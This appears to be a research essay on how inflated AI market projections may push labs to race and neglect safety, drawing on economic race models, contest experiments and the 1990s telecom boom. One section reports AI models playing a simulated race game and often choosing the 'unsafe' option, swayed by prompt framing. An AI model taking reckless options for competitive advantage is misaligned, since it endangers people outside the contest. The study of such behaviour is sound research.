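Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets players value winning differently. Each decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any player goes beyond an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player more cautious than the most reckless one has no reason to stay cautious, because its caution doesn't make a catastrophe less likely and reduces its chance of winning. In equilibrium, all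 players therefore choose the same level of recklessness, and that level depends only on the player who values winning most.

For AI, this means an inflated projection could reduce safety at every lab even if only one lab believes it. More sober projections would help only if they changed the mind of the most optimistic lab. The result holds only if one reckless lab can endanger everyone, which is more plausible when a lab loses control of a very powerful system than when its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

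Polborn also found that two competitors are the worst case and that additional ones make everyone more careful, because one player's small push is less likely to decide a crowded contest. However, his condition for equilibrium implies that this holds only when players value winning no more than they fear the catastrophe. The temptation to be slightly more reckless is proportional to

(N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

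where N is the number of players and π is the highest value anyone puts on winning, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1. If π is 1, the temptation is equally strong with two or three players and weaker with more. If π is 10, it keeps growing until there are four. A large enough prize therefore brings back the usual result that more competitors mean more danger, at least up to a point.

A later paper co-written by Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches the usual result in a different way. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. In a crowded enough market, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's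 public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the size of the prize directly. In the model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each has a business worth B, and one of them will also win a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee victory. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses and the prize.

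A lab in this model gains from hurrying because it gets its money sooner and takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. It weighs these gains against only a third of the extra danger to the industry, because the other labs bear the rest. The table shows what happens as the prize grows. The months are the time the labs take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field.

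| Prize | Computing power spent on capability | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 3 times B | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 9 times B | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The direction of these results is more informative than the percentages. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability. With a starting risk of 25% instead, the contest for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and a coordinated pace. Tripling the prize from B adds 26 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, but tripling it again adds only six, because the labs run out of computing power to move into capability research.

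Gan also finds risk compensation. If every lab has to raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. A careful lab can't do much alone. When one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%. A rule that held all three to the same slow pace would lower it to 6%.

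A bigger prize can also tempt a country to break a moratorium. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing has a safety level of 0.85. If two equally strong countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. If a disaster is worth 0 and a country racing alone is certain to win, racing is worth 0.85, so a self-interested country will prefer to race if W is above 0.3.

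### An illustration

A model simpler than any of these can separate the direct effect of a bigger prize from the effect of entry. It is an invented illustration, not an estimate. There are n identical labs. Each puts a share x of its effort into speed and the remaining 1 − x into safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the labs' speed. The winner's system is safe with probability 1 − x, in which case it earns V. Otherwise, the winner has an accident and loses L. The other labs get nothing. A lab's expected profit is

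chance of winning × [(1 − x)V − xL].

More speed makes a lab more likely to win but makes winning worth less, because an accident becomes more likely. In equilibrium, these effects balance when every lab chooses

x = (n − 1)V / ((2n − 1)(V + L))

and each lab's expected profit is V / (2n − 1). Since the winner has an accident with probability x, this is also the probability that the race ends in an accident.

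Suppose there are two labs and L = 1. If the labs come to believe that the prize is 10 instead of 1, x rises from 0.17 to 0.30. Raising the believed prize to 100 increases x only to 0.33, and with two labs it can never exceed a third. Exaggerating the prize therefore matters most when the prize and the lab's own loss are of similar size. If a lab already expects to make many times what it could lose in an accident, a forecast ten times larger won't make it much more reckless.

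If L is 0, the size of the prize has no direct effect. A bigger prize raises the gain from winning and the loss from an accident by the same proportion, since an accident forfeits the prize. Two labs choose x = 0.33 whether the prize is $1 billion or $30 trillion. The two effects also cancel if L grows in proportion to V.

But a bigger prize also attracts competitors. Suppose entering the race costs 1, and labs enter as long as they expect to earn it back. A prize of 3 supports two labs, and a prize of 9 supports five. With L = 0, x rises from 0.33 to 0.44, entirely because of the extra labs. With L = 1, x rises from 0.25 to 0.40. With only two labs, it would have reached 0.30, so the extra labs account for two-thirds of the increase.

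Labs respond to the prize they believe in, even if the real one is smaller. If the prize is really 3 but projections lead everyone to believe it is 9, five labs enter. Each pays 1 and, with L = 1, can expect to get back only 0.28, so their investors lose most of their money on average. The probability of an accident is 40% instead of 25%.

An inflated prize thus reduces safety if the lab's own losses don't grow with the prize, or if the prize attracts more labs. The first condition is easy to meet because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that many potential harms fall on people outside the company.

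A catastrophe that hurts every lab deters labs less than its size suggests. Suppose each lab loses 1 in an accident, no matter who causes it. With two labs and V = 1, x is then 0.20, compared with 0.17 when only the winner bears the loss. A lab can no longer avoid the loss by letting a rival win, so it has less reason to hold back. Dziuda gave the same reasoning for racing at a negative expected value.

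### What could reverse the effect

Business customers' demand for safety could weaken the effect of bigger prizes on safety, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition may distort labs' calculations. Damodaran's slides suggest that trust could also help an AI company charge more.

The illustration can include such customers by making a lab's chance of winning depend on its speed multiplied by its safety, x(1 − x), instead of speed alone. With L = 0, two labs then choose x = 0.25 instead of 0.33, and five choose 0.31 instead of 0.44. Each lab is safer, but attracting more labs still increases the danger. This version assumes customers can tell which system is safer before they buy.

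Liability could reverse the direct effect of the prize. If a more valuable system does more damage when it fails, and the lab has to pay for that damage, the lab's loss L might rise faster than the prize V. With two labs, if the prize rises from 1 to 10 and the lab's loss rises from 1 to 20, the effort put into speed falls from 0.17 to 0.11. Liability has this effect only if courts can identify who caused the harm and the lab has enough money or insurance to pay. It is therefore a poor deterrent to a disaster that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts.

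A prize can also encourage restraint if an accident would destroy it, especially if the lab already earns a lot. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. Multiplying all profits by ten wouldn't change the firms' choices, because their potential gains and losses would both grow tenfold.

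In this model, the growth rate of profits matters more than their size. Suppose profits grow 4% a year if both firms race and 2% if they keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, keeping pace is better for both firms once that risk exceeds about 2% a year. Even then, each may race because it expects the other to. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interested firms can restrain themselves without government intervention. A projection that makes profits seem to rise more steeply with capability would make firms willing to accept more risk.

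More investment could also fund more safety work. The illustration excludes this possibility because it fixes each lab's total effort. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, the extra resources may make AGI safer. Investors who respond to a large projection by backing one or two existing labs could therefore do less harm than investors who use the same money to start ten new ones.

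A team with a secure lead has less reason to hurry. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when all capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8. If a bigger prize raises enmity to 0.9, the same lead gives only 0.44. Large leads also become rarer as more teams enter. If capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

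## Experiments on prizes, overconfidence and cutting corners

Economic models have to assume how people respond to a prize. Researchers can test these assumptions in experiments by changing the prize or the risk for randomly chosen players and keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with real AI labs. They have tested several of the steps by which a large market projection could lead to an unsafe product, but mostly one at a time and in games unrelated to AI.

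### Numbers that shift valuations

Anchoring is the pull of one number on a later estimate. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then say what they would pay for wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Students with above-median digits offered 57% to 107% more than the others. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) ran a similar test with ordinary goods and found very weak effects, so the size of the first result is doubtful.

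Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students inspect a real house and read a booklet about it that listed a different asking price for different people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calculated that the agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the asking prices, and the students' by 48%. The agents insisted that the asking price had not influenced them.

Investors could be equally unaware of the influence of a total addressable market (TAM). But an asking price is some evidence of a house's value, so it is reasonable for buyers to give it some weight. The asking prices also differed by only about a quarter, whereas published figures for general AI differ by factors of a thousand or more. An investor may dismiss a figure that far from their own estimate.

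### Entering a crowded market

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether people join contests they are likely to lose. In each round, players received $10 and learned how many places a market had, from two to eight. They then decided, all at once, whether to enter. The best-ranked entrants filled the places and shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there were more entrants than places, their combined profit was

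profit = $50 − $10 × (entrants − places)

so five entrants too many wiped it out.

Chance decided the ranking in half of the rounds, while in the rest it depended on skill at puzzles or a trivia quiz, and players didn't learn their rank until the end. More people entered when skill counted, especially if they had volunteered for the experiment knowing that skill would count. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good. Players' forecasts of the number of entrants suggested that they expected many others to enter but thought they would beat them. The same mistake among founders could help to produce the big market delusion.

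The result has not replicated well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019), Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill counted. People who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often, mainly because the women among them did worse on a quiz about sports and current events and sensibly stayed out. In a second experiment, which used addition instead of trivia, entry did not depend on whether skill counted or whether people had volunteered for a test of skill.

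Task difficulty may also matter. In Moore and Cain's (2007) entry games, too many people entered contests that tested easy skills and too few entered contests that tested hard ones. If founders think general AI is very hard to build, overconfidence may not draw many of them in.

Real founders seem optimistic about their own chances. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs, of whom 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had such good odds. But neither the survey nor the entry games varied the size of the market, so they can't show how many more founders a larger projection would attract.

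### Spending too much to win

Once people are in a contest, they tend to overspend. In a lottery contest, players buy chances of winning a prize, as in a raffle, and nobody gets their money back. If n players care only about money and the prize is V, each should spend

V × (n − 1) / n²

in equilibrium. For a prize of $100, that is $25 each with two players and $16 each with five. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 such experiments and found that the median overspending was 72%. At that rate, two players would spend $86 between them and five would spend about $138, more than the prize is worth.

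Possible reasons include mistakes, misjudged probabilities and the pleasure of winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about 40% of participants spent money trying to win a prize worth nothing. People who compete this way would keep competing even if forecasts were more realistic, so correcting inflated projections might reduce the pressure on labs less than the models imply.

More capital may add to the overspending. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Chowdhury and Moffatt revisit Sheremeta's finding that players overspend more when they start with more money, and contrast it with an experiment by Baik and colleagues in which overspending rose and then fell as players became richer. If labs behave like Baik's players, the effect of extra investment on overspending depends on how much money they already have.

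### Sabotage and cheating

Some experiments vary the prize. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), participants acting as employees competed for a higher wage and could work harder or damage one another's output. As the gap between the winner's and loser's wages grew, they worked harder and sabotaged each other more. Sabotage was less common when the instructions called it "sabotage".

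This is good evidence that a bigger prize can encourage harmful behaviour, although damaging a rival's work is different from neglecting one's own safety tests. The bigger prize also increased honest effort, and if customers reward reliable models, some of a lab's extra effort might go into testing.

Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2010) gave people a task in which they could secretly use forbidden help. Competition made poor performers cheat significantly more, perhaps because they had little chance of winning honestly. By analogy, an AI lab that is losing might be the first to cut corners on safety.

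### A race between safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the experiment closest to an AI race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs, each as a company. The game was the race from the evolutionary models, in which unsafe rounds are faster and pay more but can lead to a setback that wipes out a company's earnings. The race lasted about nine rounds, and the prize was worth £2. Only the winner risked a setback, and that risk rose with its share of unsafe rounds to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

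The table compares what players could expect to earn from simple strategies, converted into pounds, with how often people chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 each | £1.22 each | £2.19 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 each | £0.54 each | £0.97 | 56% |
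| 90% | £1.18 each | £0.14 each | £0.24 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two reckless players could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two careful ones, yet people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Always choosing the safe option did not protect a player from a reckless rival, since that player could then expect to earn only 11p.

The researchers planned the comparison between the 60% and 90% groups before collecting data, and they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and it was significantly less careful than the other two. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices in the race.

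People responded to the risk much less sharply than theory predicts. The researchers' evolutionary model, at its main setting, predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups. The model fits the results better when it includes a lot of random behaviour. If people respond just as weakly to the size of a prize, a projection ten times larger may change their behaviour much less than the economic models imply.

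The rival's previous choice mattered more. After a rival chose unsafe, the odds that a player would also choose unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers explored these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so the results need to be tested on new players. The prize was also the same in every group.

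### AI models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* had AI models play the same race. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5, 56% for people and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5-nano's choices also depended on the prompt. When it was leading in races with three to five companies, it chose the unsafe option 6% of the time if the prompt described the company's executive as cautious, and 63% of the time if the prompt described a risk-taker.

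Some models may not have understood the game. In the researchers' tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but a model's choices in this race are still poor evidence of what a company's board would do.

AI models would be especially misleading as substitutes for investors. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), they traded an asset in a type of experiment that regularly produces bubbles and crashes among people, but they mostly kept prices close to the asset's fundamental value. An experiment that tested inflated projections on AI traders could easily find no effect even if human investors would overreact.

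### Role-playing the race

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies while AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports three facilitators' recollections of 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally, often until the final stage. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

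This is striking because many players already worried about AI risk. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Some games, however, included an earlier pause in development, which often led to a better outcome. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety.

However, the rules encouraged a race by giving teams conditions for victory and making companies pull ahead unless governments acted early. Players who delay late in the game may lose their chance to win, but deploying an unsafe system harms nobody in real life. The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

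Role-play can reveal moves that a simple model leaves out. In these games, a losing government sometimes attacked whoever was ahead, and companies secretly broke their agreements to slow down. Role-play can also let officials practise negotiating under pressure. But it can't show how often real companies would behave as the players did. Without comparison games that had smaller prizes or no rivals, it also can't show that competition caused the neglect of safety.

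### From small stakes to boardrooms

The small sums in these experiments are less of a problem than they may seem. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments with different levels of pay and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged. None of the 74 offered sums close to an AI lab's potential profits, but there is no strong reason to think people overspend or copy a reckless rival only when the stakes are trivial.

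The setting is a bigger problem. Players were anonymous, decided within two minutes and never met their rival again, whereas a lab's leaders can take advice, their staff can object, and customers may remember a failure for years. These differences should make labs more careful than the players. Other differences could make labs less careful. Players in the AI race had to press a button marked "UNSAFE", and Harbring and Irlenbusch found that a blunt label discourages bad behaviour, but a manager who shortens a test by a week can call it efficiency. The players also risked only their own winnings, while much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on outsiders.

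For these reasons, the direction of the results is more useful than their size. Larger prizes and reckless rivals plausibly tempt labs to cut corners too, but the 56% rate of unsafe choices in a £2 race is not an estimate of how often labs do so.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment varies a market projection and then measures safety choices. Researchers could design one by adapting the online AI race. One group would first guess the size of a prize that is hard to estimate. Some players in the race would then see the highest guess and others the median, while the real prize stayed the same. Both numbers would be genuine guesses, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

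Players would first write down what they expected the prize to be, which would show whether they believed the projection. They would then decide whether to enter and how safely to develop. A setback would cancel a donation to charity as well as the winner's earnings, so some of the harm would fall on others. Two more groups would help explain any effect: one racing for a prize that really was larger, and one working towards a target without a rival. Other participants could act as investors and divide money among the companies after seeing a projection, to test whether projections affect investment.

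The experiment would need more people than the original race. Its reported effects imply that players' shares of unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² / 5² ≈ 361 people

and somewhat more because paired players influence each other. The original race paid each person at most £7, so the two main groups would cost a little over £5,000.

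## Evidence from the telecom and internet booms

In the late 1990s, telecom executives and stock analysts promoted a growth rate for internet traffic that would have overstated actual traffic by a factor of more than 200 within three years. Because the boom ended long ago, it can help test whether inflated projections affect investment.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days reached a wide audience through the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which came out in April 1998. At that rate, traffic grows each year by a factor of

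2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6.

The department attributed the figure to UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom and one of the largest operators of internet backbones, the long-distance links between networks. Its endnotes cite a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a company that sold software for relieving congested networks. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who had studied internet traffic at AT&T's laboratories, told a mailing list of network engineers that Inktomi credited the claim to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell (Odlyzko 2010, *off-topic*). The Associated Press story on the department's report opened with the figure and attributed it to "the government". Apparently nobody had checked the company's estimate before it became an official statistic.

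From 1998 to 2000, UUNET's claims seem to have been mostly about capacity, meaning how much its network could carry. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote in an email that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. But a company can add capacity as fast as it can pay for it, so this growth reflects what the company expects customers to want. If investors mistake growth in capacity for growth in demand, the construction prompted by a forecast can seem to confirm that forecast.

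Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman pointed out in early 1998 that traffic was only doubling about once a year. Their *Growth of the Internet* (2001) estimated the traffic on American backbones for each December. The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1997.

| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | With doubling every 100 days |
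|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9 million–7.9 million |

After three years, the forecast ratio is between 225 and 250. The estimates are rough because most internet providers kept their traffic figures secret, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large. The consulting firm RHK estimated that traffic grew about 200% a year, or threefold. The internet pioneer Larry Roberts claimed that growth had reached fourfold a year in early 2001, according to Caslon, but Odlyzko questioned even that figure.

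The claim that internet traffic doubled every three months was roughly true for a short time. Traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, doubling every 112 days. People kept repeating the rate after growth had slowed. A simple calculation would have exposed the mistake. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, each of 150 million American users would have needed about 5 megabits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most users had modems limited to 0.028 megabits a second.

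Some analysts argued that new capacity would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, a prominent Wall Street telecom analyst, predicted that bandwidth would be "chronically scarce" and said shares in companies that supplied it were good value at any price. Britain's academic network, JANET, provided a small test when it doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998. JANET described brisk use of the new capacity in a press release, but daily traffic rose by less than a third.

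### From the figure to the fibre

Executives used the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months to attract investors. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* describes a meeting with financial analysts in 2000 at which James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited this growth as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand in the next few years.

The conclusion followed from the premise. At the end of 1997, the internet used about 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks and was doubling yearly. Private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, while voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10%. Over four years, total demand would therefore grow by a factor of

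0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4.

Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimates that the potential capacity of the country's long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, as was claimed, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold. Anyone who believed that claim had good reason to think that even a 500-fold expansion was too small.

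However, companies increased the length of fibre only fivefold, not much more than demand grew. The remaining hundredfold increase in capacity came from equipment that sends many colours of light through one fibre at once. The forecast was very wrong about demand, but without the advance in optics the glut would have been far smaller.

American telecom companies' capital spending peaked at more than $100 billion in 2000, though only part of it paid for long-distance fibre. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, as did Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network.

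It is harder to tell how much of this spending the traffic claim caused. A 1996 law had opened American phone markets to new competitors, capital was cheap, and the actual growth in traffic, which doubled every year, would have justified a lot of building. Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time and summarized their answers in a second message, *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010). Newcomers at small companies had tended to take the claim seriously, while veterans of large networks had known by the late 1990s that it was false but kept quiet in public. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and at least one had found the claim useful in fights over budgets, because nobody examined expansion plans closely if they believed the internet was growing that fast.

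AT&T's internet division told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. At a meeting at the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded the division's managers that it was only about doubling. AT&T's own traffic was quadrupling, so the company was gaining market share rather than losing it, yet many of the people at the meeting seemed disappointed. The story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

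This fits the suspicion that managers use projections to justify plans they already have. Even then, a projection can affect investment if the people who control the money would have refused to fund the plans without it. The telecom boom is good evidence that executives and managers used an inflated figure to raise money, but much weaker evidence of how much less they would have raised with an accurate one.

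Global Crossing was hurt by rivals who believed inflated demand forecasts, even though its own was about right. Its original plan for its Atlantic cable assumed that demand would double each year and that competitors would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits they needed. Several competitors got them, encouraged by forecasts of much faster growth, and the extra capacity ruined the plan. Global Crossing's expansion on land added to its troubles. The case resembles Polborn's model, in which the most optimistic competitor sets the pace for everyone.

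### Adding ".com" to a name

The telecom boom happened only once, so we can't observe how it would have gone without the traffic claim. Companies that renamed themselves after a fashionable technology offer a larger sample. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 listed companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that general market movements don't explain, added up to about 74%.

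Companies that added ".com" to their names saw similar share price gains however much business they did on the internet. This makes it hard to argue that investors were responding to new information about future sales. Other research found larger gains when a company announced further strategic changes along with the new name, so investors didn't always ignore substance. Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gains faded, but their sample ended before internet shares crashed in 2000. After the crash, companies that removed ".com" from their names earned abnormal returns of about 64% over 60 days, according to Rau in *Name Changes*.

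Researchers repeated the test with blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind bitcoin. Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, found that companies adding "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names had positive abnormal returns for two months, but the returns turned negative after five. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of blockchain related name changes on corporate performance*, found a lasting premium, along with more volatile shares and lower profitability in the short term. The two studies replicated the initial jump but disagree about whether it lasts.

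Studies of blockchain announcements, whether or not the company changed its name, found a similar pattern. *I am a blockchain too* covers 713 announcements and reports an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day, with higher returns for speculative plans. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) found that vague first announcements by American companies multiplied in late 2017, when bitcoin's price was soaring. Most of the initial gains on these announcements disappeared within 30 days, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Many Talked, Few Walked*.

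A company gets no money from a higher share price unless it sells new shares or borrows against its value. Investment funds provide better evidence that labels move capital, because a fund receives the money its investors put in. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005), in *Changing Names with Style*, found that mutual funds renamed after a fashionable investment style attracted abnormal inflows of 28% over the following year. The funds' performance didn't improve, and the inflows were similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name.

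Companies have also renamed themselves during the AI boom. In April 2026, the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out AI chips. Fortune (2026) noted that it had no history in the field. Its shares rose as much as 872% that day, according to The Star's *Myseum takes flight after Allbirds in fresh AI rebrand wave* (2026), and closed the next day more than 300% above their price before the announcement, according to Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026). An unnamed institution also agreed to provide $50 million in financing to buy chips. This was real capital, but Nvidia sold that much about every two hours, judging by the quarterly revenue in 24/7 Wall St.'s *A Shoe Company Rebranded as an AI Firm and the Stock Jumped* (2026).

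The studies show that some investors will pay for an association with a promising market without checking whether the company can profit from it. A large estimate of the total addressable market could influence the same investors. But a new name, unlike a market projection, contains no number, and most of the renamed companies were small, with shares that can jump on a few buy orders. The studies can't show that such an estimate influences the professionals who finance AI labs.

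### What a boom leaves behind

Some economists think that overinvestment has benefits that are easy to overlook when investors lose money. Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that major technologies spread in two periods. In the first, speculative finance pays for new infrastructure, usually far too much of it, until a crash. In the second, industry puts the infrastructure to productive use. Huber's doctoral thesis (2021) goes further by putting bubbles at the centre of a theory of innovation.

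Odlyzko's slides describe a "traffic taker" who estimated the traffic on a proposed English railway line in 1844. He counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed the same number for every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the result to allow for development. By his calculation, sheep alone would earn investors 15%. Railway shares crashed later in the decade, but Britain kept the lines, and their traffic and revenue grew about tenfold between 1850 and 1900.

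Cheap fibre helped internet companies after 2001 in a similar way. Even if total demand had doubled every year from then on, it would have taken about seven years to catch up with the growth in potential capacity. Customers gained, as did the buyers of bankrupt owners' networks, while the original investors lost money. Carriers apparently never used much of the fibre, because better fibre came on the market, but some pulled the new fibre through empty ducts they had laid during the boom.

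The usual reply is that AI companies are spending much of their money on chips, which lose value faster than fibre, as the fall in H100 rents since 2023 suggests. The price of sending data also fell quickly, and Odlyzko calculated that, with traffic doubling yearly, a 25-year contract for undersea capacity was useful for only about three years. But the owner of an old fibre could multiply its capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends, while the owner of an old chip has to replace the chip itself. An AI crash would leave buildings and power connections that, like the empty ducts, could last for decades, but the chips would be useful only if someone found work for them soon.

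### How far the comparison goes

The telecom boom can't show whether competitive pressure reduces safety work, because unused cables don't endanger anyone. Pressure to meet investors' expectations contributed to a huge accounting fraud at WorldCom, but hiding costs from shareholders is very different from shortening a safety test. Perez's argument also concerns financial losses, and cheap infrastructure would do little to make up for a serious accident caused by haste.

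The companies that buy the most computing power for AI are richer than the newcomers of the telecom boom, many of which depended on borrowed money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. A mistaken forecast is less likely to bankrupt such a company, at least until its spending outgrows its income. The company could also act on the mistake for longer, since it doesn't need to persuade a lender every year.

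AI companies are also earning much more from their technology. In 2000, internet connections brought in less than $25 billion in the United States, compared with about $300 billion for the whole telephone industry. Mobile phones carried less than a tenth as much data as the internet but earned about twice as much, so even accurate traffic forecasts would have been little help in predicting profits. AI investors can look at sales directly. Anthropic's revenue doubled about every 100 days over seven quarters. However, internet traffic grew almost as fast in 1995 and 1996, and the costly mistake was to assume that this growth would continue.

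Finally, computing power for AI has been scarce, whereas much of the fibre from the telecom boom sat idle. NewBird AI justified its plan by claiming that customers had already reserved all the capacity due to come online by mid-2026. Scarcity is evidence of real demand, but it may not last. Internet companies also faced a shortage of equipment in 1997 and had a glut four years later.

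## Whether projections drive AI spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a total of up to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), so the planned increase is about 80%.

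Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but the total is still too large for research firms' estimates of the AGI market to be the cause. It is about 80 times The Business Research Company's estimate for 2026 and more than six times the estimate from Zion Market Research, the highest of the research firms. A company that took either figure seriously would have built far less. If projections are driving the spending, they must be the bigger ones, such as total addressable markets (TAMs) in the tens of trillions of dollars or the labs' forecasts of their own revenue.

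### Commitments for later years

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

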